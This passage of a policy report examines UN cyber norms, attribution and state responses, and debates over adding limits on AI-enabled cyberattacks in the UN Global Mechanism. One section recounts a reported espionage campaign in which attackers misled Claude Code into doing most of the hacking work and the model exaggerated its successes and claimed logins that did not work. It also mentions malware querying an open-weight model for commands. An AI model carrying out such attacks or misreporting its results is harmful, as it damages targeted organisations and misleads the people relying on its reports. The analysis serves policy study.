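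UN negotiators can write down the first three elements. The group is all member states, the behaviour is in the text, and its authority comes from the General Assembly's endorsement. Negotiators cannot create the fourth by drafting, and Hollis and Finnemore criticise those who concentrate on wording "as if dictating the contours of a norm makes it a reality". On their account, a norm usually starts when an advocate frames a problem and finds an organisation in which to promote a solution. Supporters then win others over through incentives, persuasion and social pressure. If enough governments join, the rest may follow quickly, though nobody is good at predicting when.

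In *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, Finnemore (2017) argues that UN processes have some influence on governments that identify with the UN, and that advocates can appeal to those governments' desire for a good reputation. Such appeals should work better on a government that wants to be seen as a good UN member than on one that has already accepted isolation, such as North Korea.

Insincere promises can also matter. Hollis and Finnemore point to the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which the Soviet Union accepted human rights commitments that it did not intend to honour. Activists held the government to these commitments, which had an effect over time. When Hollis and Finnemore were writing, experts disagreed about whether China's 2015 pledge not to spy for commercial advantage was also insincere.

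The comparison with Helsinki has limits. Soviet dissidents knew when the police had arrested their friends, but few citizens know what their country's hackers are doing abroad, and the evidence is mostly secret or highly technical. Outside researchers and security companies do some of the monitoring that the dissidents did, but they seldom have much influence inside Russia, China or Iran.

Habit can also work against the norms. If states repeat a practice and nobody objects, others begin to expect it. Hollis and Finnemore think the United States indicted five Chinese officers in 2014 to stop commercial spying from becoming normal. They suspect it stayed silent about Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, for a similar reason, since admitting to the attack might have encouraged similar attacks. By that logic, governments that accept hidden access to power grids as unavoidable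 are helping to create a norm that permits it.

### The dispute over failure

The most pessimistic accounts date from the collapse of the UN expert group in 2017. *The UN GGE is dead*, published by the European think tank ECFR, questioned whether diplomatic consensus can shape what states do in cyberspace. Alex Grigsby of the Council on Foreign Relations published *The End of Cyber Norms* that year, and the lawyer Anders Henriksen wrote the similarly titled *The end of the road for the UN GGE process*. A year later the Internet Governance Project (2018), a group of academics, attacked Washington's faith in norms as the key to resolving conflicts between states, though it granted that diplomacy was better than conflict. More recently, Brent's *Geopolitics keeps overruling cyber norms, so what’s the alternative?* argues that governments have built cyber weapons into their strategies and left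 the norms behind.

Tikk and Kerttunen, who advised the Estonian and Finnish experts in the UN talks, are often grouped with these writers, but their argument is different. In *Parabasis* (2018), they reject the view that the talks collapsed in 2017. They think the expert groups never had a real prospect of dealing with the most serious security questions, so failing to agree on them was no great loss. They worry more that the earlier, successful reports paired alarming language about threats with soft recommendations on routine cooperation. Yet they also say these recommendations would solve most cybersecurity problems if governments carried them out. On this view, the norms should not be judged as arms control.

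Others saw a temporary setback. The first expert group also ended without a report, as Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Turning down the heat on cyber norms* points out, and the talks recovered. The Strategist's *Controlling cyber conflict* includes a suggestion that norms could develop among like-minded states first and attract others later. Later groups did reach consensus, so the optimists were right about the talks themselves.

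*Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) provides the best evidence for slow growth. In the last working group, the number of states that spoke rose from 77 at the first session to 88 at the eleventh, with a notable increase among African states. Delegates mostly reaffirmed old texts early on, but later discussed particular steps, such as a checklist for carrying out the norms. Protecting critical infrastructure was one of the three topics raised most often across the agenda.

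But much of this evidence is about meetings. Eleven more states speaking at them means that the norms have a larger audience, but most of those states were never likely to attack a power grid. Dominioni and Persi Paoli also found that states had been cautious about anything more ambitious, partly because of worries about sovereignty. The pessimists and the optimists can often both be right, because the pessimists are looking at attacks and the optimists at diplomacy.

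A third account is that states hold back for reasons other than the norms. A state may refrain from blacking out a rival's cities because the rival could do the same to it, or might respond with missiles. The attack could also harm the state itself if it shares banks, suppliers or software with the victim. Or the state may prefer to save its hidden access to the rival's systems, since intruders usually lose such access once they use it. This account fits the record fairly well. China is accused of entering American power systems but not of switching them off. Russia caused blackouts in Ukraine, which had little ability to retaliate in 2015, and has not caused one in the United States.

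Poland is a harder case for the self-interest account, because it belongs to NATO. Russia may have judged that the worst likely response was more sanctions. If so, it was right, judging by the public record.

### What evidence would separate these readings

The three accounts make different predictions about how states treat weak countries. If self-interest explains restraint, states should hold back against rivals that can retaliate and attack those that can't. If the norms matter, states should also show some restraint toward countries that can't retaliate. Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine count against the norms here, but they are a single case, in which the attacker had already seized the other country's territory, and prove little about other countries.

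Researchers could also compare attacks on similar targets. Norm (k) protects authorised emergency response teams but not the many private security companies that do nearly the same job. If states attacked the companies more often than the teams, and the difference appeared only after 2015, that would be decent evidence that the norm mattered. Finding enough cases would be difficult.

The reactions of uninvolved states would also help show whether the norms are shared. The EU, Britain and NATO supported Poland, but they are its allies and would probably have done so regardless of the norms. If India, Brazil or Indonesia had condemned an attack on heating plants in winter, with nothing to gain by it, the case for a shared global expectation would be much stronger.

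The best evidence would be the internal records of a government that planned an operation and dropped it. They could show whether officials cited norm (f), international law, the risk of discovery or the loss of access. Those records will stay secret for decades, and it would be hard to name one attack that the norms demonstrably prevented. For now, self-interest seems to explain most of what states do, and the slow growth of norms explains a fair amount of how they talk about it.

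### What governments have done at home

The norms other than the prohibitions look more successful. The members of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, subscribed in principle to all eleven norms in 2018 and later drew up a checklist of practical steps. In 2019, Australia, Britain and Canada published accounts of how they were carrying out each norm. UNIDIR hosts an online survey that lets any government do the same, and the last UN working group discussed a voluntary checklist of its own.

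A checklist helps a small ministry find out what it lacks, such as a law on computer crime or a team to handle incidents. It is less useful as evidence of compliance, because governments fill in the surveys themselves, nobody audits the answers, and the governments that publish tend to be those with progress to report. Checklists are also poorly suited to the prohibitions in norms (f) and (k), since every government would report that it had not attacked anyone.

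It is also unclear whether the norms caused changes in national law. The EU adopted its first directive on network security in 2016, requiring operators of essential services to protect their systems and report serious incidents. These requirements are close to norm (g), but the European Commission had proposed the directive in 2013, two years before the norms existed. China's Cybersecurity Law of 2016 also imposes duties on operators of critical infrastructure, and the Chinese government had many domestic reasons for it. Governments mostly pass such laws because they fear attacks on their own territory.

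The norms may have had more influence in countries that were starting from nothing, where officials needed a template and could use a UN text to ask for money and training. Dominioni and Persi Paoli found that states raised capacity building under every part of the agenda. Capacity building may prevent more harm than the prohibitions do. States' interest in it also suggests that governments carry out the norms that make them safer but are much less reliable about following those that restrict what they do to others.

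### Which limits on AI states might keep

A limit on AI agents that spread without control is the one states are most likely to keep. NotPetya gave governments a good reason to avoid weapons they can't contain, and an agent that copies itself and picks its own route could do more damage. Most states probably don't want to release such agents anyway, but a written agreement not to release them might still help a cautious official win an argument against a reckless one, and it would reassure states that others had reached the same conclusion.

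Requiring human authorisation for operations with serious effects is also fairly promising. Governments like to control their own forces, and few would want an AI agent to start a war without their approval. Proxies are the weak point, because a state that wants deniability has a reason not to know what its proxies' AI agents are doing. The EU accuses Russia of contracting out malware development to private companies and tolerating criminals whose work is useful to it.

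A ban on AI-enabled attacks on essential services would probably fare about as well as norm (f). Strong states would mostly observe it with each other in peacetime. In war they would claim exceptions, and the attack on Poland suggests that some would also break it against a country they were not fighting. The ban would still give victims clearer language for accusations. That would help if other governments were willing to use it, though Britain has not always cited the existing norms.

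States are unlikely to give up AI-enabled spying or pre-positioning. They already do both and benefit from both, and the present norms hardly cover either. As for limits on capability, no major cyber power has publicly given up an offensive capability because of the eleven norms. A promise to protect models from theft would be more realistic, since it resembles the defensive norms that governments already carry out in their own interest.

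The record since 2015 may even overstate how much restraint to expect with AI-enabled attacks. Some of that restraint came from the effort a serious attack required. A state has good reason to save a foothold in a foreign power grid if skilled people spent months getting it, but less reason if an AI agent can find another quickly and cheaply. Easier access would also put such attacks within reach of governments whose restraint has never been tested.

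## How a breach is detected, attributed and answered

The UN framework has no inspector to investigate a suspected breach, no court to rule on it and no penalty for the state responsible. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto action against itself. The victim's government therefore has to investigate, decide whether to accuse anyone, and look for allies willing to join a response. A red line on AI-enabled attacks would depend on the same process if states added it to the eleven norms.

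### From an intrusion to an accusation

Somebody first has to notice the attack. A blackout is obvious, although grid operators may need time to rule out a faulty update or a broken part as the cause. Spies try to stay hidden, and their victims often learn of them from a security company or a friendly intelligence service.

Investigators then try to work out which machines the attack came from, who was operating them, and whether a government was behind those people. Each question is harder than the last. Attackers usually work through hijacked or rented computers in other countries, so an internet address proves little. Analysts identify a group by comparing its tools, targets and working hours with those of earlier operations. To connect the group to a government, they generally need intelligence, such as intercepted messages, or a mistake by the attackers. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on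 ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary of the July 2026 plenary, records complaints that states use proxies so they can plausibly deny involvement.

Under norm (b), states weighing this evidence should consider "all relevant information", including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the extent of the consequences. In 2021 the experts added that accusations against states "should be substantiated", which Kastelic treats as an expectation, not a legal duty. The norm sets no standard of proof and doesn't require anyone to publish evidence, so a government can name a culprit and keep its reasons secret.

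In the last working group, Russia argued that claims of attribution must rest on "undisputable technical facts", which in Kastelic's view goes beyond norm (b). But Russia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations has also warned of "false flag" attacks, in which the attacker plants clues that point to another country, and that no universal method exists for identifying perpetrators. If technical clues are that easy to forge, hardly any accusation could meet Russia's standard.

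Even a government that is confident it knows who carried out an attack may say nothing. It may want to protect an informer or a trade deal, or it may fear retaliation. Governments that do speak up are slow to do so, partly because they want allies to join them. The EU and Britain took about half a year to blame Russia for the December 2025 attack on Polish energy plants.

### Asking for help

Under norm (h), a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack can ask another state for help, and the other state should respond if the request is appropriate. The guidance suggests that the other state offer whatever help it reasonably can, but a refusal also counts as a response. In their 2025 United Nations report, states recommended common templates for such requests, so that the receiving state gets complete and accurate information and can act faster.

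Tonga told the July 2026 plenary that existing partners assisted quickly after a 2025 attack on its health system, and that it later made a joint public attribution with Australia and New Zealand, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. Its delegate credited relationships built before the crisis. The Dominican Republic drew a similar lesson from ransomware attacks on public services in its region, that direct technical cooperation between two countries mattered most.

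A government without such partners may not know whom to call. The Global Points of Contact Directory, launched in May 2024, is meant to solve this by listing a diplomatic and a technical contact for each participating state. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) traces the idea to the 2013 expert report, more than a decade before the launch. In Russia's original proposal, as described in PIR Center's *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?*, the diplomats would arrange consultations and handle political issues, while the technical contacts would share incident data and provide assistance.

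Ninety-two states had nominated contacts by the launch. Digital Watch put the number at 116 in February 2025, with nearly 300 individual contacts. Russia told the 2026 plenary that 125 states had joined, which leaves 68 UN members that have not.

The UN's disarmament office tests the directory every six months with a "ping", an email that asks each contact to confirm receipt within 24 hours. Most states took part in the first one, in June 2024, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states*, and the office called the December 2024 test successful. It also helped run a four-day simulation in March 2025, and Canada has supported holding a second one in autumn 2026. But the Dominican Republic was still asking the UN in July to share the response rates, and Russia complained of "dead contacts", so it is hard to know how many entries work.

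A ping is also easy to pass. A contact who takes 20 hours to reply has passed, but in the British evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, the model typically needed about 15 hours to break into a hardened network.

States disagree more seriously about what the directory is for. Russia sees it as an alternative to public accusations and says some states ignore its requests for political reasons. Germany told the same plenary that "a certain state" kept sending it identical messages after the German cybersecurity agency had replied and recommended involving a second authority. The two delegations may have been describing the same correspondence, though Germany did not name the sender. Kiribati pointed out that in a small administration every message takes time from the team that defends its networks.

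According to the United Nations transcript of the previous day's session, Britain argued that a victim may reasonably decide not to use the directory when an attack is clearly part of a deliberate state campaign, and that the directory does not affect the victim's right to attribute attacks. This is sensible, since a request for help would reveal to the attacker what the victim had found. The directory is therefore most useful against criminals, or when a government doesn't know that somebody is misusing computers on its territory. It could also help a state warn others that its AI agent had got out of control, provided the state was willing to admit that the agent was its own.

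### What governments can do in response

The mildest response is joint public blame. On 19 July 2021 the United States, Britain, the EU and NATO issued statements about attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email software, which had affected tens of thousands of organisations. The United States blamed hackers linked to China's security ministry, while the EU said only that the activity had come from Chinese territory. China denied responsibility, and Western agencies have since exposed further Chinese intrusions, including Volt Typhoon's hidden access to American infrastructure. The statements did at least come with technical advice for defenders.

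Indictments usually contain more evidence than diplomatic statements, because prosecutors must prepare a case that could persuade a jury. In July 2025, Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese citizen, at a Milan airport on an American warrant. US prosecutors accused Xu of taking part in the Exchange attacks for Chinese intelligence. Such arrests are rare, because most of the foreign officers the United States has charged with hacking stay in their own countries, where it cannot arrest them. The main known effect of the charges is that these officers can't travel freely.

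The EU created a sanctions regime for cyberattacks in 2019 and first used it on 30 July 2020, against six people and three organisations from Russia, China and North Korea. It froze any assets they held in the EU and banned the individuals from entering. Every member state has to agree to a listing, and those listed can challenge it in the EU's courts, so governments need some evidence that they are willing to disclose. The sanctions have little direct effect on a military officer with no money or travel plans in Europe, and Russia attacked the Viasat satellite network less than two years after the first listings.

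**Countermeasures** are steps that would otherwise be unlawful, such as disrupting a server abroad. International law allows them only in response to a breach of binding law, so breaking a voluntary norm, including any future voluntary norm on AI, would not be enough by itself. A government that takes countermeasures against the wrong country breaks the law itself.

No state has clearly announced a cyber operation as a countermeasure. The nearest public case came around the day of the November 2018 US midterm elections, when US Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts. The interruption was brief, and people linked to the company were running new campaigns by 2020.

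A government can also take unfriendly but lawful steps, which don't require a prior breach. Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran on 7 September 2022 after an attack on its government systems. A few days later, another attack, which Albania also blamed on Iran, hit its border-control computers.

### The dispute over an international attribution body

Kastelic reports that Cuba, China and Pakistan called in the last working group for an impartial international mechanism to attribute attacks. States that object to attribution by individual governments regard it as politicised and subjective. Vietnam suggested agreeing on technical standards, and Iran suggested a dedicated legal regime. Other states, including the United States, Germany, France and Switzerland, described attribution as a sovereign decision or explained how they make that decision independently. The group's final report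 does not mention this disagreement.

The supporters of an attribution body have a reasonable point, whatever their motives. Most countries can't investigate a sophisticated attack, so when the United States accuses China, they have to take one side's word for it. India or Brazil might find it easier to condemn an attack if a body they trusted had examined the evidence first.

The opponents have practical reasons as well as legal ones. Their best evidence often comes from spying, and they would not share it with a panel that included the accused state's experts. An attacker could also use an international inquiry to delay a response, or treat the lack of a finding as proof of innocence. The record on chemical weapons is discouraging, since Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN investigation in November 2017 after it had named those responsible for attacks in Syria.

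A 2017 RAND Corporation study, funded by Microsoft, instead proposed a consortium of researchers and companies with no governments in it. This would avoid vetoes, but the consortium would have no intelligence service to link hackers to whoever paid them, so it would probably be better at establishing how an attack worked than who ordered it. That would still be useful for AI-enabled attacks, because how the attack worked may be part of the alleged breach.

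### The campaign that Anthropic reported

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic's staff noticed suspicious activity involving Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The company hasn't explained in detail how they spotted it, though the attackers' accounts were making thousands of requests, at peak times several a second. Over about ten days the staff worked out the extent of the operation, banned the accounts as they found them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. The company published a report on 13 November.

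Anthropic described an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It judged with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They misled Claude about the purpose of the work and breached a small number of the targets. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people intervening at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude also exaggerated its successes and sometimes claimed to have login details that did not work.

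Csernatoni and Pawlak call this the first publicly reported large-scale AI-assisted operation. Anthropic could estimate how many decisions people had made only because it could read the attackers' instructions and the model's replies.

Outsiders could check very little of the report. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as internet addresses, that other defenders could have looked for in their own systems. Several security researchers criticised it for this. The report also did not set out the evidence linking the group to the Chinese state. Some of this secrecy was defensible, but Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence, and a sceptical government could fairly ask for evidence beyond the company's own account.

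China rejected the accusation. In the United States, a House committee invited Anthropic's chief executive to testify, and one of the company's researchers appeared at a hearing in December. No government seems to have made a formal attribution of its own. The campaign probably fell outside norm (f) anyway, because it was espionage.

### Evidence from hosted and open-weight models

The provider of a hosted model may hold account details, payment records, IP addresses and the full text of a customer's requests. Investigators can compare the times of those requests with the victim's logs. A match would be good evidence that the model was used in the attack, and might also give them a lead to the customer.

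This evidence doesn't last, because providers often delete business customers' exchanges within weeks unless the exchanges have been flagged for review. It may also lead only to a stolen payment card or an illegal reseller. And a government can't count on help from a provider in the country it is accusing. A capable intelligence service will presumably learn from the 2025 campaign and run models on its own computers for its most sensitive operations, so providers' logs will tend to expose careless states and those without good models of their own.

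The developer of an open-weight model gets no such records, but some traces may survive elsewhere. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that sent written instructions to Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned. The team linked the malware with moderate confidence to a Russian military hacking group. Analysts could read the instructions because they were inside the malware, and the attackers reached the model through an outside hosting service, which could have kept logs. If the attackers had run Qwen on their own machines and sent only the finished commands, the victim would have had much less evidence.

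### Proving who attacked and proving that AI did it

AI could make cyberattacks harder to attribute. Analysts have long relied on human habits, such as reusing a favourite piece of code or keeping a working day that matches Moscow office hours. An AI agent can write new code for every target and work at any hour, and two rival states using the same model may leave similar traces. A model can also imitate another group's style, which makes false flags easier. States at the July 2026 plenary called AI a "force multiplier" that speeds up attacks, so investigators may also have more cases to handle. AI can also help investigators sort through evidence, but it can't supply missing clues.

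Showing that AI carried out an attack is a separate task from identifying who was responsible. Investigators may prove from intercepted orders that a military unit caused a blackout, but not know whether its staff or an AI agent issued the commands. An AI provider's logs may show them exactly what the model did, but not who was paying to use it. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, because ordinary scripts are also fast.

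The possible red lines differ in how much of this they require:

| Rule | Proof that a state was responsible? | Proof that AI did the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Norm (f) as it stands | Yes | No |
| Ban on AI-enabled attacks on essential services | Yes | Yes |
| Human authorisation for serious effects | Yes | Yes, and that nobody approved the effects |
| Promise to prevent foreseeable harm by AI agents | Yes | Yes, and that the harm was foreseeable |
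| Capability limit | No | No, a test of the model is enough |
| Release limit | Only if it binds states | No, but evidence of the release and the model's abilities |

For a ban on attacks on essential services, the second proof, that AI was used, mostly burdens the victim. An accused state is unlikely to admit the attack and deny only that it used AI. But uninvolved governments, which would rather not take sides, could use doubts about AI's role as a reason to stay silent. States could avoid this by banning such attacks whatever tools the attacker uses and mentioning AI only as an example, although the ban would then come close to repeating norm (f).

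A rule on human authorisation can't avoid the problem in that way, because it concerns how people and machines divided the work. Such a rule would need evidence like Anthropic's count of four to six human decisions, which came from a hosted model. But when a state runs its own model, only that state has the records.

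## How a proposal passes or fails in the Global Mechanism

A limit on AI-enabled cyberattacks can become a UN cyber norm only if none of the Global Mechanism's 193 members objects. In the last working group, South Africa and Bangladesh each proposed norms on AI, but neither proposal was included in the final report. Proponents have more time in the Global Mechanism, but it has kept the working group's consensus rule, and governments still disagree about whether the UN needs new norms.

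### The calendar and the veto

The Mechanism works in five-year cycles. In each of the first four years, states hold a plenary and meetings of two informal working groups, which UN documents call dedicated thematic groups. In the fifth year, they hold a review conference. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026), from an EU-funded research project, notes that the conference can change how the Mechanism works but does not decide whether it continues.

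The chair serves for two years, and Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, holds the post for 2026 and 2027. Delegates elected López by acclamation in March, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that Russia nonetheless complained that the UN's disarmament office had steered the nomination and given states too small a role in it.

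| Date | Event | What a proponent of an AI limit could get |
|---|---|---|
| 7–11 December 2026 | First thematic group meetings | A discussion, but no decision |
| 2027 | Second plenary | Agreed language, if nobody objects |
| 2028 | A new chair | More or less prominence for AI |
| 2030 | Review conference | Changes to the forum's own rules |

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. They can't meet that deadline in the Global Mechanism, because its thematic groups can't make decisions and its next plenary is in 2027.

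Consensus means that no state objects when the chair puts a text forward, so a government can dislike a sentence and still let it through. A government can also block a sentence without making a speech, by telling the chair that it cannot accept the wording, which is then usually weakened or removed. A state can even hold back a line on AI that it does not oppose until it gets a line on sanctions or a treaty.

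Because the Global Mechanism is permanent, states are also under less pressure to agree. Delegates in the old working groups had to accept a text by the last day or leave without one, and EU Cyber Direct credits that pressure with producing the groups' results. A government that dislikes an AI norm in 2027 can now suggest coming back to it in 2028. EU Cyber Direct hopes that regular sessions, at which states have to show what they have done since the last one, will create the pressure that the deadline once did. That may well work for contact lists and training, but it is less likely to persuade a government that never wanted the norm.

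### From a working paper to an agreed text

Only a government can put a proposal into the negotiations. It would normally circulate a working paper, read out its wording in the plenary, and look for other states to support it. The plenary is a poor place to bargain, because most delegates read out prepared statements and the list of speakers can be long. On the morning of 21 July 2026, 30 delegations left over from the day before were still waiting to speak about threats. López repeatedly asked for shorter speeches, but nine speakers were still on the list near the end of the meeting, according to the automatic United Nations transcript.

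The two thematic groups are meant to allow closer discussion, with experts present. One deals with specific security challenges and the other with capacity building. UNODA describes both as "policy-oriented" and cross-cutting, so either can draw on all five subjects of the agenda. Their conclusions go back to the plenary, which decides by consensus. Agreed text then goes to the General Assembly's First Committee as part of a resolution.

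A proposal can do well in a thematic group and still fail in the plenary. The technical staff a government sends to the group may find the idea sensible, while its diplomats in the plenary have instructions to accept no new norms. A proponent needs to learn about those instructions early, and usually has to ask about them in that government's capital, not in New York.

### How outsiders take part

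Most people who understand AI-enabled attacks work for companies, universities or research groups, and they need accreditation to attend the plenaries. Under the rules published by UNODA, a group that has consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council informs the secretariat of its interest. Other groups apply during an annual window and are accredited if no state objects. A state that objects must tell the chair, but it doesn't have to give its reasons. The chair may then consult for up to three months, and can put the applicant forward again only by consensus, which presumably has to include the state that objected. Accreditation lasts for the rest of the five-year cycle.

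In the first round, governments blocked 50 of the 92 applicants. Many of those organisations run networks or study attacks on them, according to EU Cyber Direct, and the chair's consultations did not change the objecting states' minds. UNIDIR reports that some states then said the objections deprived the forum of expertise, while others replied that the agreed rules allow objections and that these help to keep discussions from becoming political. The rules do allow objections, but they also ask states to use the procedure "judiciously", which is hard to reconcile with blocking more than half of the applicants.

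Accredited groups get little time. After the debate on threats, López gave each of them a strict three minutes and had to cut off the speaker from the Kenya ICT Action Network before the end of the statement. The rules also make outsiders' role purely consultative and require their contributions to be "apolitical", which makes it awkward to campaign for a red line. A speaker who presented test results, or explained how an AI agent had got into a hospital's network, would be less likely to break the rules than one who told governments to sign an agreement.

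Outside groups can bypass the plenary by submitting written contributions for the Mechanism's website or joining the chair's online meetings, which are open to anyone interested. The Association for Progressive Communications, or APC (2026), a network of digital rights groups, delivered a statement at one of these meetings on 17 July, three days before the first plenary opened. Side events also need no accreditation for the agenda item. Latvia, Estonia and Oxford Information Labs, a British consultancy, arranged a briefing on frontier AI and cyber threats during the plenary week.

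Outside organisations can probably contribute most usefully through a friendly government, which can use their ideas even if Russia keeps them out of the room. Italy, for example, told the plenary that its statement on norms drew on contributions from four organisations that Russia had objected to, according to the United Nations transcript of that session.

### What happened to AI in the last working group

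The working group of 2021 to 2025 had a general mandate to develop norms. That mandate evidently did not prevent governments from raising AI, since they proposed norms on it in 2024. EU Cyber Direct writes that the group had no mandate to address AI, which is correct in the narrow sense that the mandate did not name the technology.

In March 2024, South Africa called for a norm to protect against AI-powered cyber operations and attacks on AI systems. The proposal did not specify what governments should stop doing, so a state that wanted to comply would not have known whether to give up AI-enabled attacks altogether, avoid certain targets or just improve its defences. In a later session, Bangladesh suggested that states ensure that AI built into ICT systems on their territory is transparent, accountable and unbiased. This wording was clearer, but it would not have restricted attacks.

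In 2023, China proposed that all countries commit to the non-proliferation of offensive cyber technology. The proposal did not mention AI, but it was the closest any government came to proposing a release limit. It would have run into the dual-use problem immediately.

None of the three proposals got consensus, and neither did any other. Kastelic's list of national proposals, which is incomplete, contains more than thirty. Kastelic also counts more than 800 interventions on norms over the group's eleven sessions, and the EU and Russia each spoke 22 times and Britain 21, so the proposals did not fail for lack of discussion.

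Russia, China and Iran made most of the proposals on that list. Western governments regard many of them as threats to free speech or to their own policies. Russia wanted norms against hostile information campaigns and against accusing states without proof and then imposing sanctions. Iran wanted one against using advances in technology for economic or political coercion. A Western diplomat who agreed to reopen the list of norms for AI would have expected to face these demands next. That probably hurt South Africa's idea more than any weakness in its wording. States outside Russia's circle also wanted new norms. El Salvador, whose ambassador now chairs the Mechanism, asked for better protection for people who break into systems in good faith to fix their flaws.

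The 2025 report's treatment of AI fits this explanation. All members accepted a paragraph saying that AI lowers the barriers to malicious activity, so the subject itself was not the obstacle. They could agree to the paragraph because it described the problem without committing anyone to anything.

Even practical advice met resistance. The chair drafted a voluntary checklist of steps for carrying out the eleven norms. Singapore, Malaysia, Australia and Ireland supported it, the United States, Egypt and Russia had reservations, and Cuba and Iran opposed it. States finally "took note" of the checklist and agreed to keep updating it in the Mechanism, aiming to finish it there. Proponents of AI limits therefore have at least one unfinished text on norms to work with.

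### Why governments disagree about new norms

The governments that want to concentrate on the existing norms include the EU's members, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and South Korea. They mainly argue that states already break these norms, so adding more would not help. The EU came to the July 2026 plenary with a written account of the laws and institutions it uses to carry out each norm, and asked other states to share theirs.

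Small states have a more practical reason for taking the same position, since a government still implementing the first eleven norms has little use for another. According to the United Nations transcript, Tonga told the plenary on behalf of the Pacific Islands Forum's members that many of them were still working out which infrastructure to designate as critical and how to respond to incidents. Malawi called the framework "cumulative and evolving", but said that its strength would depend on states' commitment to the norms they had already agreed, not on adding more.

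These arguments are sound, but large cyber powers also have a selfish reason to prefer the present list of norms. It leaves them free to spy, to pre-position themselves in networks and to attack lawful targets in war, and a new norm might take away some of that freedom.

Russia, Iran and Cuba want a treaty. Belarus, Nicaragua, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela have co-sponsored Russia's concept for one. Cuba told the July plenary that voluntary norms depend on each government's political will and are only a step towards binding ones. Russia has argued that voluntary norms favour states with advanced technology. Cuba and Iran have questioned the norms' legitimacy because the experts who wrote them in 2015 came from only twenty countries.

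This last complaint has some merit, even though the whole General Assembly later endorsed the list. The case for a treaty is weaker on enforcement. Even with a treaty, a state that was attacked would still have to work out who did it. Some of the treaty's supporters have been accused of serious attacks themselves, so Western governments doubt they would comply. Those governments also expect Russia's treaty on "information security" to cover online speech.

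Brazil, South Africa, Egypt and Singapore are among the states that think the Mechanism can both carry out existing norms and write new ones. Brazil said in July that there was room for both, "as long as there is consensus". It also insisted that any new norms be negotiated in the Mechanism, and complained about initiatives outside the UN that try to shape what states do. This makes Brazil a natural partner for a proponent of a norm on AI, but Brazil also credits the existing norms' long life to their focus on actions instead of specific technologies, which is an argument against such a norm.

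South Africa seems to have become more cautious since 2024. In its July statement on norms, it did not repeat the call for a norm on AI. It said that implementing the existing norms would reveal gaps, and that states could then update the framework where required. It asked the security group to begin with norms (f), (g) and (h), the three on critical infrastructure. This approach is slower than asking for a new norm, but it gives sceptical states less to object to.

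China has supported both approaches. In the working group, it argued that new norms and better implementation could go together. When the group finished, China joined Russia, Iran, Cuba and others in a statement. Kastelic cites the statement as a sign that some states expect the Mechanism to discuss a new legal regime.

### What governments said about AI in July 2026

Delegations readily agreed that AI had made attacks worse. South Korea said that the most advanced models had transformed the threat since states adopted the 2025 report. Canada described models that find unknown flaws by themselves and coordinate multi-stage attacks. Greece expected such capabilities to become widely available soon. France said more cautiously that AI had made attacks faster and larger but had not yet fundamentally changed their nature. Almost all the delegations that warned about AI added that defenders could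 use it too.

They differed over what the Mechanism should do about it. According to the UN transcript of the debate on threats, the United States wanted practical work on the eleven norms and no new binding agreements. It said a treaty was impossible while some members were attacking others, and told delegates to proceed by building on what they had agreed, "not by searching for gaps that do not exist". It did not mention AI, but it threatened that countries using cyber operations to hurt others would "pay a heavy price".

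One sentence in the American statement could still help a proponent. In it, the United States said that states should not conduct or knowingly support malicious cyber activity targeting critical infrastructure. Norm (f) is narrower, covering only unlawful activity that causes damage or impairment. The EU left out the same conditions when it told the plenary that states should not use tools such as ransomware to disrupt critical infrastructure. Neither was offering to change the text, but a government that describes the norm so broadly in public will find it a little harder to argue that an attack by AI agents falls outside it.

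China asked for much more, proposing new international rules for emerging technologies and a global system of standards for testing the risks of large AI models. It said that a new generation of models had made a theoretical danger real, and criticised "small circle governance" by "a certain country", clearly the United States. It may have meant arrangements such as Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme.

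France shares part of this worry and warned of a new divide between countries that can access the leading models or independently assess their risks and countries that can't. Its remedy is far more modest than China's. It wants the thematic groups to work out how the existing framework, especially the voluntary norms, applies to AI.

Morocco was more open to changing the list. Its delegate said that the norms should not be fixed when threats and technologies such as AI were developing so fast, and asked the thematic groups to propose ways of enriching them. (The automatic transcript names the speaker as "Bangladesh", but the speaking order suggests it was Morocco.) Pakistan came closest to a red line. It wanted clear commitments that critical infrastructure, especially healthcare, energy and water, would stay "strictly off-limits during peace and conflict". These commitments would apply whatever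 tools the attacker used. They would also protect power stations that are lawful military targets, so armed forces that expect to fight a war would resist them.

An AI proposal must also overcome objections about where it belongs. New Zealand noted that other UN bodies were already discussing how to govern AI, and said the Mechanism should not duplicate them and should keep to what AI means for cybersecurity. Israel also warned against duplication and wanted the approach to threats to remain technology-neutral. Neither argument rules out a limit on how states use AI in attacks, since no other UN body deals mainly with state conduct in cyberspace. Both would be a problem for China's testing system, which concerns the models themselves. López, the Mechanism's chair, also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and so will know what is happening in both, but that doesn't decide which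 of them should handle a proposal.

Iran wanted the forum to deal with threats that states had already identified before moving on to new ones, and its own list included disinformation, false accusations and sanctions on technology. If other states accepted this order, the forum might not reach AI for years. Russia was willing to talk about AI, but mainly about American technology companies that work for the armed forces while presenting themselves as neutral suppliers, and a debate on that would soon become a quarrel about the United States.

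### The thematic groups' first meetings

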